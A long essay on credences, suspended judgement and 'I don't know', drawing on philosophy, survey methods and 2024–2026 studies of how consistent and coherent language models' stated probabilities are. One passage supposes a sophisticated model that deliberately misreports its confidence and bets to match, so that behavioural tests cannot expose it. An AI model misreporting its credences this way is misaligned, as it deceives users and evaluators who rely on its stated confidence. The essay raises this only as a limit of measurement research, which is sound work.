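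The thresholds also help check sincerity. The formula takes its scale from the stated probabilities, so if a model added ten points to every probability it stated, z would rise by ten points too. But the model would then seem to switch ten points too late when making decisions. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds are evidence against a large bias of this kind. When a weaker model switches in the wrong place, the error could be in either its reports or its decisions.

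### What a high score leaves open

Concordance compares different cases. Suppose a model's confidence that a patient has kidney disease is around 5 per cent for a healthy young adult and around 60 per cent for an elderly patient with diabetes. Even if both figures vary by several points each time the model is asked, their order stays the same. A high concordance score therefore doesn't show that the model has an exact credence about either patient.

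It also doesn't rule out a range. Every decision prompt required one of two answers, so a model couldn't answer that it was undecided. If speaker A had to accept or refuse every sardine ticket, A might buy one at 50p today and refuse it at the same price tomorrow. The formula could fit A's choices with a value near 0.55 and a low β, but it would fit the choices of a careless person with an exact credence of 0.55 in the same way. Of the two, only A would be insensitive to small improvements in the price. Smolin and Wilder's bets offered 2, 4, 9 or 19 points, which are too far apart to test this.

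The prompts also told the models to reason before answering, so a model might have formed its view only while reasoning. Speaker C, who has never thought about the neighbour's sardines, might likewise reach about 0.3 whenever anyone asked. Whether C already has a credence of 0.3 before being asked depends on what a credence is. If a credence can be a disposition, C's tendency to arrive at 0.3 may be enough. If it has to be a state that exists before the question and causes the answer, consistent answers don't prove that C has one.

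### Different reasoning, different confidence

Smolin and Wilder also tested how much a model's confidence depends on the reasoning it happens to produce. They used Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, with 30 cases from each domain. For each case, the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning without having to give a number. They then continued each piece five times, asking for a probability each time, to get 25 answers per case.

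About half of the variance in a model's answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning that preceded them. Suppose five pieces of reasoning about the sardines lead to average answers of 40, 50, 55, 60 and 70 per cent, which have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the answers that follow each piece also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the reasoning accounts for half of the total variance. Knowing which piece came first would reduce the standard deviation of the answer from about 14 points to 10.

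Philosophers have suggested that a model's beliefs might belong to the trained model as a whole, to a persona it adopts, or to a single conversation. In a further test, Smolin and Wilder asked all 16 questions after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Answers given after one piece usually predicted other answers after the same piece better than they predicted answers after a different piece, but they predicted both to some extent. A model's confidence therefore seems to be partly shared across conversations and partly formed within each one.

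Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a sharper contrast when they asked three models for probabilities of future events. They checked three rules:

- The probabilities of all the possible outcomes should add up to 1.
- A film can't be more likely to score at least 95 per cent with critics than to score at least 90.
- Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.

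They tested each rule in ten scenarios. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every model broke almost every rule in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked related questions in the same conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 3 of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in 1.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that these models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation that keeps separate conversations consistent. Random variation could explain some of the failures, since two numbers that each vary by a few points will rarely add up to exactly 100 per cent. The good results within a conversation are also weaker evidence of a credence than they seem, because a model that can see its own answer of "55 per cent" can work out that the next should be 45, even if the 55 was arbitrary.

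For a model like this, "70 per cent" may accurately report the view it has reached in the current conversation but poorly predict what it would say in another. B could notice this by remembering yesterday's answer, but a model usually can't unless someone gives it a record of its other conversations.

### Numbers that contradict each other

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that language models of the time often broke the rules of probability in much the same ways as people. Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger models updated their probabilities more consistently when given evidence.

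The result also depends on how researchers measure confidence. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode off, whether each of three labels applied to a text and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was off by an average of 0.29 for token probabilities and 0.12 for the confidence the model stated. In 196 of 480 pairs, the token probabilities favoured "no" both for a statement and for its negation. The stated probabilities tended to add up to slightly more than 1 and the token probabilities to much less than 1, so the two methods can't both be accurate measures of one coherent credence.

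Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a system from TypeSafe that answers with probabilities instead of text. It missed by only 0.06, but that was still about five times what random variation between repeated answers would produce. They cite another study in which GPT-5 passed this kind of check almost perfectly, so the failure isn't common to all models.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measured confidence by counting how often a model repeated an answer. They asked two-step questions, such as "Who is the mayor of the city where this author was born?", then gave the model the answer to the first step and asked only for the second. That should make the question easier, but a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model was less consistent on the easier version 31 per cent of the time.

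Matta and colleagues offer two possible explanations, that the model's credences are incoherent or that the frequency of its answers doesn't match its credences. Chance probably contributed too, since they asked each question only 16 times and a share based on 16 answers can easily be ten percentage points off. When the model stated its confidence instead, it broke the rule in only 4.9 per cent of cases, but mainly because it nearly always reported being almost certain, and a model that reported 100 per cent for everything would never break this rule.

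Updating coherently doesn't always improve a model's results. Suppose a model gives a 50 per cent probability that its neighbour had sardines, and says a fishy smell in the kitchen would be 60 per cent likely if she did and 20 per cent likely if she didn't. After learning of the smell, it should move to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 75 per cent. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared models' probabilities with what their own earlier numbers implied. Some ways of presenting the evidence produced almost exactly the implied change, while others produced answers that seemed to come from a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often led to better results on the task. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' initial probabilities described the world poorly. A model that departed from its stated numbers may have been using knowledge that those numbers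 left out.

### Decisions that add information

If a model's stated probability contains all the information the model uses to decide, its decision should add no information about the facts. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent probability of having a disease, then diagnoses half of them with it. If 40 per cent of the diagnosed patients have the disease and only 20 per cent of the others do, the decisions contain information that the stated probability doesn't.

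In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran this test with four model configurations on four medical tasks. In all 16 combinations, the decisions contained some information that the stated probabilities lacked. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, but by only about 5 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning. The configurations that did well on this test didn't always have the most coherent probabilities.

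The models may not have been leaving anything out of their reports, because a sincere model with an unstable credence could fail the test. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so that neither would influence the other. If the model reaches a slightly different view in each conversation, its decision works like a second guess from the same person, which Vul and Pashler found could add information to the first.

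Passing it isn't enough either, because a model that chose both its reports and its decisions at random would pass. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions shifted consistently as the stated probability rose. They found a clear failure in only one of the 16 combinations, Llama's decisions about children with a fever.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, compared models' confidence on ordinary question sets with their behaviour in interactive tasks, including whether they bet in the direction of their stated beliefs, and concluded that the two don't align. Smolin and Wilder got better results for newer models, but on single decisions about fully described cases, so their results don't show that the problem has gone away in longer interactions.

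### Confidence that depends on how you ask

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested 15 model set-ups, from small open models to commercial ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol. Each gave the probability of a claim before and after reading a sentence that made the claim more or less likely. All 15 shifted in the right direction on average, by between 16 and 29 percentage points. In 13 of them, the shift was smaller when the sentence began with "Someone said that" than when it presented the information as something the model had learned. This could be a sensible response to hearsay, so it isn't good evidence of incoherence.

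The effect of the answer's form is harder to justify. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of a single number, the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale fell for all 15 models, by 7 to 39 percentage points, although the evidence was the same. Either the model's confidence changes with the form of the answer, or one of the forms produces an inaccurate report of it. In both cases, an answer of "100 per cent" may partly reflect the form of the question.

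Repeating a question can also change the answer. In *From Drift to Coherence*, models repeatedly answered the same multiple-choice question, each time with their earlier answers in view. Their probabilities drifted at first, although the models received no new evidence.

### Beliefs that give way under challenge

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile than its belief about Paris.

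Dies and colleagues measure this fragility with probes instead of verbalised confidence. A probe first sorts statements into those the model believes, those it disbelieves, and those on which it has no view. It then estimates the probability of each believed statement given each other statement the model doesn't disbelieve. A belief's stability is the share of those other statements that leave its probability above a threshold. If 176 of 200 such statements do, the belief's stability is 0.88.

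They applied the measure to 12 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, in three domains. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The same statements also tended to be unusually fragile across models, so the measure reflects more than random noise in each model.

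Dies and colleagues then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain (83.3 per cent). Their measure of stability is close to resilience, except that it depends on what the model already accepts or leaves open rather than on new evidence. A model that says "90 per cent" about both Paris and Oslo may be sincere both times, but the listener can't tell from the number that the model will give up one answer more easily.

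The probes' probabilities were also close to coherent, usually needing adjustments of only 0.015 to 0.062 to satisfy the rules. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) likewise found that models' internal probabilities followed the evidence better than their stated ones in the early rounds of strategic games, although the updating got worse as the games went on. These results suggest that some of the incoherence arises when a model puts its confidence into words. But Yamin and colleagues warn that researchers train many probes on examples labelled true or false, which adds outside information. Some of what a probe finds may therefore come from its training and not from the model's beliefs.

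### Which models and which questions

The evidence that a language model has a single credence is strongest when a capable model makes one judgement about a fully described case. It is weaker when researchers compare separate conversations, turn off reasoning or use small models.

| Models and questions | What the results favour |
|---|---|
| The most capable models in Smolin and Wilder's study, judging a described case | One credence, though not necessarily an exact one |
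| Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 after different reasoning on the same case | A credence that changes between conversations |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B on Filbry and colleagues' forecasting questions | Coherent probabilities within a conversation, but not across conversations |
| Llama 4 Scout on Yamin and colleagues' medical tasks | An unstable credence, or one that its stated numbers report poorly |
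| Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, on Li and colleagues' questions about labels | No single coherent credence behind both measurements |
| The weakest models in Smolin and Wilder's study | A rough ordering of claims by confidence, and perhaps no numerical credence |

None of these results shows that a model has no credence. A low score could mean that a credence exists but has little effect on the answers, or that the formula linking the two is wrong.

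Good predictions also can't show that a report is sincere. Yamin and colleagues note that their tests wouldn't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated model. Suppose a model's credence in sardines is 0.7, but it reports "40 per cent" and makes every bet as if its credence were 0.4. Its behaviour would match that of a model whose credence really was 0.4. A strict interpretationist might say that the two models don't differ. Keeling and Street would say that they could, and that finding the difference would require evidence about the states that produce the behaviour.

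## Having no credence and saying "I don't know"

Speaker C has never thought about the neighbour's sardines and has no credence about them. If someone asks, C will probably say "fifty-fifty" or "I don't know". But people in at least five different states of mind give those answers, including some who have thought hard about the question.

| State of mind | Example |
|---|---|
| A credence of exactly 0.5 | You are about to toss a coin that you know to be fair. |
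| A credence that spans 0 to 1 | You are about to toss a coin of unknown bias, and no number seems too high or too low for heads. |
| Suspended judgement | You have thought about whether God exists and remain undecided. |
| Never having considered the question | Until now, you had probably never wondered whether Charles de Gaulle took a walk along the Seine on 24 July 1967. |
| Lacking the concepts to consider it | A Stone Age hunter can't wonder whether the Higgs boson exists. |

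Only the person with the fair coin can give "50 per cent" as an exact credence. Saying "I don't know" distinguishes these people even less, because none of them knows the answer to the question in their example.

### Suspending judgement

The philosopher Jane Friedman argues in *Suspended Judgment* (2013) that being agnostic about a question takes more than believing neither answer. Otherwise, you would have been agnostic about de Gaulle's walk all your life, and Stone Age hunters would have been agnostic about the Higgs boson.

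Requiring the agnostic to have considered the question doesn't fix the definition. In one of Friedman's examples, a man starts to wonder whether Friedman's mother was a juror in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. Before he gets far, the plumber arrives and he drops the question. He has considered it and believes neither answer, but he has stopped thinking about it without suspending judgement.

Resisting a belief is not enough either. Someone terrified of spiders may refuse to believe anything about how well spiders see, because even a passing thought about spiders is unbearable. This person wants to avoid the topic and has no view on it.

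Friedman also rejects the proposal that agnostics lack a belief because of their evidence. Suppose someone is agnostic about life on Mars because there is no way to find out, and then NASA announces a test that could settle the matter. The reason for having no belief is gone, but the person is still agnostic until they change their mind. Friedman concludes that suspending judgement involves an attitude of its own, which represents the person as undecided. An agnostic does have an opinion about the question, a roughly neutral one, though Friedman allows that someone can suspend judgement while favouring one side.

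How suspended judgement relates to credence is less clear. On one simple view, belief is a credence of 1, disbelief is a credence of 0, and suspended judgement is any exact credence in between. Friedman has argued elsewhere that a person's evidence can require a credence of 0 in a claim and still permit them to suspend judgement about it. *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* replies that this argument conflates two notions of rationality, and also two ways of lacking evidence. Even if the reply succeeds, the simple view has the awkward implication that someone who is 99 per cent confident of rain is agnostic about it.

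C is not an agnostic about the sardines, because C has no attitude to the question at all.

### The argument that you have no credence either

Mahtani's *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* sets out an argument that would put almost everyone in C's position.

1. Your credence in sardines is the number you would give if someone made you name a betting rate.
2. So it is the number you give in whichever possible situations are most like the actual one, except that someone makes you name a rate.
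3. Many such situations are equally like the actual one, and your number varies between them.
4. So there is no such thing as *the* number you would give.
5. So you have no credence in sardines.

Mahtani replies that the same steps would prove that you have no resting heart rate and no height. Your height is the distance from your head to your soles when you stand up straight, but you might stretch your neck a little or slouch imperceptibly, and nothing settles which posture counts.

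Mahtani rejects these conclusions and argues that you do have a resting heart rate, a height and a credence in sardines, but vague ones. Mahtani admits that accepting the conclusions is less outrageous than denying that anyone is tall, as the philosopher Peter Unger did. But accepting them would make it hard to explain why a doctor takes your resting heart rate seriously. Your resting heart rate can't just be the last measurement anyone took, because it can change between measurements.

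This is a good defence of speaker A, but it may also wrongly imply that C has a credence. If a bookmaker made C name a rate, C's answer would vary too. If that were enough for a vague credence, nobody who understood a question could lack a credence about it. The comparison with heart rate is weaker for C. Your heart is already beating before the doctor measures it, but the bookmaker's demand makes C think about the neighbour's cupboard for the first time, so it may create the credence it is supposed to measure. Similarly, there may be a fact about whether you would like a dish you have never tasted, but you don't yet have an opinion of it. Mahtani acknowledges that the argument's first step, identifying a credence with a betting rate, is open to challenge.

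### Ignorance as a range from 0 to 1

Some defenders of credal sets, including Joyce, have held that if you have no evidence about a claim, your credence in it should span the whole range from 0 to 1. Rinard (2013) raises two objections in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*.

The first concerns comparisons. You are certain that an urn called GREEN contains only green marbles, and you have no information about the colours in another urn, MYSTERY. One marble will be drawn at random from each. You should clearly be more confident of getting a green marble from GREEN than from MYSTERY, so every function in your credal set must give the first outcome a higher number than the second. Since no function can give the first more than 1, every function must give the second less than 1. Your credence in getting a green marble from MYSTERY therefore can't span the whole range from 0 to 1.

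Leaving out only the endpoints doesn't help. Rinard adds an urn of a million marbles, all green except one. Your credence in drawing a green marble from this urn should be exactly 0.999999, and you should be more confident of drawing green from it than from MYSTERY. That rules out every number 0.999999 or above for MYSTERY.

Rinard credits Schoenfield with a similar argument that doesn't involve urns. You should be more confident that the neighbour has sardines than that she has sardines in olive oil, because the second claim entails the first but not vice versa. A function that gives 0 to sardines can't give a lower number to sardines in olive oil, so the two credences can't both span 0 to 1.

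Rinard's other objection is that the full range can make learning impossible. Suppose you know that either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly a tenth of them are, and your credence that all are green spans 0 to 1. Someone draws a green marble. A function that gave p to "all green" now gives it

p / (0.1 + 0.9p).

This is higher than p for every function except those at 0 and 1, which don't change. But the range as a whole stays the same, because some function ends up at every number between 0 and 1. For example, the function now at 0.5 started at 1/11. The table compares this with two other starting points, assuming that each marble goes back into the urn before the next draw.

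| Green marbles drawn | Starting from 0 to 1 | Starting from 0.01 to 0.99 | Starting at exactly 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One | 0 to 1 | 0.09 to 0.999 | 0.91 |
| Two | 0 to 1 | 0.50 to 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| Three | 0 to 1 | 0.91 to 0.99999 | 0.999 |

Even after four billion green marbles in a row, someone who started with the full range would be no more confident that all the marbles are green. Again, leaving out the endpoints makes no difference.

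One reason to use the full range is that without evidence you seem to have no grounds for excluding any number. Rinard answers that someone with no evidence should be far from certain, which already excludes numbers close to 0 and 1. Another reason is that, for all you know, the proportion of green marbles in MYSTERY could be anything. But even Joyce accepts that you can have an exact credence when you don't know the chance. In a case that Rinard adapts from Joyce, a fair coin decides whether you get an urn of blue balls or an urn of red ones. The chance of drawing blue from your urn is then either 0 or 1, and you don't know which, but your credence in blue should be exactly 0.5.

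Any exact range that replaced the full one would have arbitrary endpoints, so Rinard suggests reading a range as a statement that your credence lies nowhere outside it, without specifying anything about the values inside. Both "0.00001 to 0.99999" and a slightly narrower range can then accurately describe your attitude to MYSTERY, although the narrower one is more specific.

These objections concern rational credences, and an irrational person might still have a credence that spanned 0 to 1. C doesn't have one, because even a credal set that contains every value for sardines includes many comparisons, such as that sardines are at least as likely as sardines in olive oil, and C has made none. If C said "0 to 100 per cent", a listener would reasonably suppose that C had thought about the question and found no number too high or too low. On Rinard's weaker reading, that answer would be true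 of anyone with a credence, even someone who was certain, so the listener would learn nothing about how likely the speaker thought sardines were.

### What "I don't know" means

Someone who says "I don't know whether she has sardines" denies knowing, but people can be very confident without knowing. Suppose speaker F saw the neighbour buy sardines last week. F's credence that she still has some is 0.95, but she may have eaten them, so F doesn't know and "I don't know" is literally true. But a listener who is planning dinner will conclude that F has no useful idea, because a helpful speaker with a credence of 0.95 would have mentioned it. In a later paper, Friedman describes suspended judgement as the "I don't know" or "I can't say" option, and a listener would naturally take F to be in that state.

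F hasn't lied, because F believes what the words literally mean, but the answer is badly misleading as a report of confidence. F may escape blame because, as Marsili observes of "perhaps", people tend to hear understatement as prudence. F could give the same answer out of prudence or to keep the sardines a secret. But someone who has just seen the tins in the cupboard would be lying if they said "I don't know", because they do know.

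The effect of saying "I don't know" also depends on the question. "Does she have sardines?" is about the cupboard, while "How likely is it that she has sardines?" is a request for a degree of confidence. A person about to toss a fair coin can truly say that they don't know whether it will land heads, but it would be false for them to say that they don't know how likely heads is.

| Speaker | "I don't know" in reply to "Does she have sardines?" | "I don't know" in reply to "How likely is it?" |
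|---|---|---|
| F, with a credence of 0.95 | True but misleading | Withholds a strong opinion |
| Someone with a credence of exactly 0.5 | True and not misleading | Withholds an exact credence |
| A, whose credence spans 0.4 to 0.7 | True and not misleading | Withholds the view that 20 and 80 per cent are both wrong |
| Someone who has suspended judgement and has no view of the chances | Accurate | Accurate |
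| C, before giving the question any thought | Accurate | Accurate, and better than any number |

On a test of knowledge, a "don't know" answer can hide partial knowledge. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the “Don’t Know” Response Option*, a study of questionnaires about autism, explains that researchers often add "don't know" as an option to discourage guessing, because guessing can inflate people's scores. But a person may be able to rule out one or two of the choices without being sure which of the others is right. Someone who can rule out two of four choices has at least an even chance of being right if they pick the likelier of the remaining two, compared with one in four for someone who has no idea. If both tick "don't know", the questionnaire records them as equally ignorant.

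C could do a little better than "I don't know" by saying "I've never thought about it", so that the listener learns that C hasn't weighed any evidence and might reach an answer with a few minutes' thought. The person who lacks the concepts should say "I don't know what that is". If you ask someone who has never heard of the Higgs boson whether it exists, "I don't know" is true, but it suggests that they understood the question.

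### Numbers formed because someone asked

Suppose the questioner won't accept "I don't know", and C says "30 per cent". Whether this is sincere depends on what happened between the question and the answer.

C may have thought about the question before answering. Most kitchens C has seen contain tinned fish, but it is usually tuna, and perhaps three in ten have sardines. If this left C with a credence of about 0.3, C formed that credence in response to the question and then reported it. The usual test compares a report with the speaker's state of mind at the time of speaking, so the answer is sincere even though the credence is only ten seconds old. People often form opinions only when asked, for instance about a friend's new coat.

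Or C may have said the first number that came to mind, just to end the conversation. Then there is no credence for the number to match. This can happen even after someone has thought about the question, because the thinking may not have produced a credence. If someone had demanded a number from Friedman's man as the plumber came in, he would have had to invent one.

It is hard to say which of these is more common. People in Mahtani's betting example pick the exact figure on a whim, but that doesn't show that they invent the whole answer. A person can choose the third decimal place on a whim and still have a view about the first. If they would never have said 0.9, their answer at least partly reports what they think.

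Asking C a related question, such as how likely the neighbour is to have any tinned fish, is a better test than a bet, because C might stand by an invented number in a bet just to be consistent. Tinned sardines are tinned fish, so if C has thought about the cupboard, the second number should be at least 30 per cent. Someone making up numbers might easily say 20. Passing would be only weak evidence of a credence, since C could work out the logic without having any view about sardines.

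You can have a credence about a question you have never considered, so answering it need not involve forming a credence or inventing one. You have probably never considered whether there is a live giraffe in your neighbour's kitchen, but it would be odd to say that you had no view until now, because you would have been astonished to find one there yesterday. C is a purer case of having no credence, because by hypothesis C has no such expectations about the sardines.

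A question can also make someone suspend judgement. Friedman imagines another reader who hears the question about the bank robbery trial, sees at once that they have no relevant evidence, and becomes agnostic about it. If C reacts the same way, "I don't know" will report an attitude that C has just formed, and any number would misrepresent it.

### Made-up numbers and bullshit

If C says "She has sardines" without any opinion on the matter, C is bullshitting and, on Marsili's view, not lying. Marsili's example is a politician described by Jonathan Swift, who considers only whether it is convenient to affirm or deny a claim, and never whether the claim is true.

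An invented number can be worse than an invented assertion, because it may be a claim about the speaker. "I'm 70 per cent confident that she has sardines" describes C's state of mind. If C is aware of having no view, C knows the description is false, so saying it is a lie even by the traditional definition. "There's a 70 per cent chance that she has sardines" only expresses a degree of confidence. Since C has no credence to misstate, saying this is closer to bullshit, though the difference hardly matters to a listener who is about to rely on the number.

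"Bullshit" is a harsh word for someone who makes up a number to be polite to an interviewer. Unlike Swift's politician, they may care a lot about the truth but have no credence to report. They can easily avoid misleading anyone by saying "I really have no idea, but put me down for 30 if you need a number".

### When "50" means "no idea"

The same problem arises in surveys that ask for percentages, where people answer 50 suspiciously often. In 1999, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin proposed that some people write "50" to mean "fifty-fifty", in the sense of "I don't know". Their two studies asked about relatively unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. There was an excess of 50s when people could write any number, but it disappeared when they had to choose from a scale with marked options.

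If that explanation is right, "50" can be sincere and still mislead. The person has no idea and uses the number to express that, but a researcher who reads it as a probability will get the wrong result. Suppose 80 people out of 100 think their risk of a disease is 5 per cent, and the other 20 write "50" because they have no idea. The average answer is 14 per cent, nearly three times the figure given by everyone who had an opinion.

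In *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) looked for ways to redistribute the excess 50s. Throwing out every 50 would be a mistake, because some people who write "50" mean a probability of 50%.

One way to find out whether people mean 50% as an estimate is to ask them. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, had 1,020 people judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years and say whether each answer was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. People were more likely to say they didn't know when they answered 50% than when they gave any other number. People with less education and weaker numerical skills answered 50% more often because they more often didn't know the chances.

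The study also compared the answers with facts about people's health. Numbers that people explained as "don't know" had weaker correlations with their age, their illnesses and their visits to specialists. This is good evidence that the explanations were honest, since a made-up number should correlate less with someone's health than one based on what they know. But there may still have been some correlation, so some people who said they didn't know may have had a rough idea.

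The response format also affects how often people answer "50". In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (2018), Bruine de Bruin and Carman randomly assigned people in a representative Dutch sample to write a number or mark a point on a line from 0 to 100 per cent. Those who used the line gave fewer 50s, especially if they had weak numerical skills, and their answers predicted health at least as well. The line may have stopped people from writing "50" to mean "I don't know", or it may have helped them to form an estimate. The drop in 50s doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it would also occur if people with no idea marked some other point.

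Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, identifies empty answers without asking people to explain them. In a US survey conducted between 1999 and 2001, people imagined investing $1,000 in a mutual fund and gave the lowest and highest amounts it might be worth a year later. They then gave the percentage chance that it would be worth more than various sums. Someone who says the lowest possible value is $600 should put the chance of more than $500 close to 100 per cent. Gouret allows for some looseness in what people mean by "lowest", but treats an answer of 50 per cent in this case as uninformative.

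By this standard, at least 65 per cent of the 50s conveyed no information. But 50s made up at most 70 per cent of uninformative answers, and most of the others were round numbers such as 20 or 85. People with no idea therefore don't always write "50". This is a problem for the 2008 Health and Retirement Study, which asked people who answered "50" about the stock market whether they thought a rise and a fall were equally likely or they were just unsure. The follow-up question separated a credence of 0.5 from having no idea, but the study didn't ask it of people who had made up a different number.

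The evidence is mixed. Using data from the Health and Retirement Study, Kleinjans and van Soest found that rounding could explain almost all the 50s for three of the four questions they considered. Someone with a credence of 0.46, for example, might round it up to 0.5. Gouret objects that they assume in their model that only a 50 can be completely uninformative. In Giustinelli and colleagues' dementia survey, people who first said "50" were also hardly more likely than others to have an imprecise probability. The topic probably matters, since many people have some idea of their own health but none of next year's share prices. "50" often means "no idea", but the proportion found in one survey can't be applied to another.

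Some questionnaires include instructions to use the number this way. *The Perceived Ability of Gastroenterologists, Hepatologists and Surgeons Can Bias Medical Decision Making* describes a test of 50 general-knowledge statements, such as that the Euphrates runs through Baghdad. The instructions are to click "50%" if you are completely unaware or uncertain whether a statement is true. Someone who has never heard of the Euphrates can sincerely follow that instruction. So can someone who has weighed what they know about Iraqi rivers and finds the statement equally likely to be true or false, and their recorded answers will be identical.

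## What language models do when offered a range or the chance to abstain

Most tests of whether a model has a single credence require one number or one choice in response to every prompt, so the model has no way to be undecided. Some researchers have instead let models give a range, list several possible answers or decline to answer. The resulting reports can be calibrated, sincere, or useful for telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Few experiments test more than one of these qualities.

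### Asking for a lower and an upper probability

The most direct method is to ask for a range. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with lists of possible answers, and had the models write the list when a question lacked one. They asked for the smallest plausible probability and the largest defensible one for each answer, and asked again if the lower bounds added up to more than 1.

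Suppose the question is what an unlabelled tin contains, and the model gives these ranges.

| Contents | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sardines | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Beans | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Peaches | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The lower probabilities add up to 0.6, so the ranges pass. Lower probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 would fail because they add up to 1.2, and no probability function can give the three answers a total above 1.

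For a single answer, Yang and colleagues score the model's uncertainty by the width of the range, which is 0.3 for sardines. For the whole question, they subtract the sum of the lower probabilities from 1, which gives 0.4 here. This is the probability that the model hasn't committed to any particular answer. A model that gave each answer exactly one third would score 0, because it would have committed all of its probability, although it favoured no answer. The score therefore separates ignorance from indifference. (It is a quick substitute for the widest range of any group of answers, which can't be larger.)

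The prompt doesn't specify what a range should mean, so even a model with an exact credence of 0.45 in sardines could answer "0.3 to 0.6" as a margin of error.

### Noise in the question and lack of examples

To test whether the ranges reflect a lack of knowledge, Yang and colleagues made up a word puzzle. A hidden rule moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then moves the last letter to the front, so APPLE becomes NCCYR and then RNCCY. Some letters also change to lower case at random. GPT-5 mini saw examples and had to transform a new word. Capitalization didn't affect the grading.

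More examples should reduce the model's uncertainty about the rule, but they can't reduce its uncertainty about which letters will be lower case, because the case is random and RNCCY and RnCCY are equally good answers.

When the model had 80 examples and the chance of lower case rose from 0 to 50 per cent, its single stated confidence fell steadily, but the range scores hardly changed. When that chance stayed at 25 per cent and the number of examples grew, the stated range narrowed roughly in step with the model's errors, but its single stated confidence stayed low even after it had mostly learned the rule.

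The single number may have been reasonable, because if the model took capitals to matter, it was right to be less confident of any exact output when there was more noise. But it combines both kinds of uncertainty, so the range is more useful to someone deciding whether to supply more examples. The experiment doesn't test calibration, because the range's width isn't a forecast of how often the model will be right.

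### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Yang and colleagues then tested the methods on real questions. They used MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and the single-answer questions from two open-ended sets, MAQA and AmbigQA. A method's grade is the chance that it assigns more uncertainty to a randomly chosen wrong answer from the model than to a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1.

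| Model and questions | Single stated confidence | Width of a stated range | Range from five repeated reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.862 | 0.880 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.793 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.747 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 | 0.730 | 0.698 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.713 | 0.598 |

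Asking for a range helped Gemini on all three sets. It made almost no difference for GPT-5, whose gap of 0.003 on MMLU-Pro is much smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On MMLU-Pro, asking for a range raised Gemini's score from 0.733 to 0.786, but some of that gain may come from considering the alternatives. When Gemini was asked instead for its four best answers and a confidence in each, its confidence in the top answer scored 0.765, more than half of the way from 0.733 to 0.786.

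A stated range can be more useful than a single number, depending on the model. The grade depends only on the order of the scores and would be the same if every range were half as wide, so it doesn't measure calibration.

The width of a model's ranges can predict errors without describing the model's own state. A range that starts at 95 per cent can be at most 5 points wide, while a range around 60 per cent can be much wider. Suppose a model has exact credences but reports 95 per cent as "93 to 97" and 60 per cent as "45 to 75". Its wider ranges would go with more errors, but only because they repeated the information in its single numbers. A better test of sincerity would offer the model a choice between a bet on its answer and a bet on a coin of known bias, and check whether it had no stable preference when the coin's bias lay inside the stated range.

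Some questions have several correct answers. England and Wales, for example, both hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup. To detect such questions, Yang and colleagues borrowed de Finetti's idea and asked models to price a $1 bet on each answer, with the prices adding up to $1. The spread of these prices identified ambiguous questions better than the other methods they tried, including ranges and asking directly how likely a question was to be ambiguous.

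### The answer with the highest lower probability

The stated ranges also help explain which answer a model picks. Suppose a model gives England a range of 40 to 50 per cent and Wales 20 to 90. A cautious chooser compares the lower ends and picks England. A bold one compares the upper ends and picks Wales, as does someone who compares the midpoints, 45 and 55.

On AmbigQA, the models most often gave the answer with the highest lower probability, which is the maximin rule. This rule matched their answers better than choosing the answer with the highest upper probability, the highest single probability or the highest average probability over different readings of the question.

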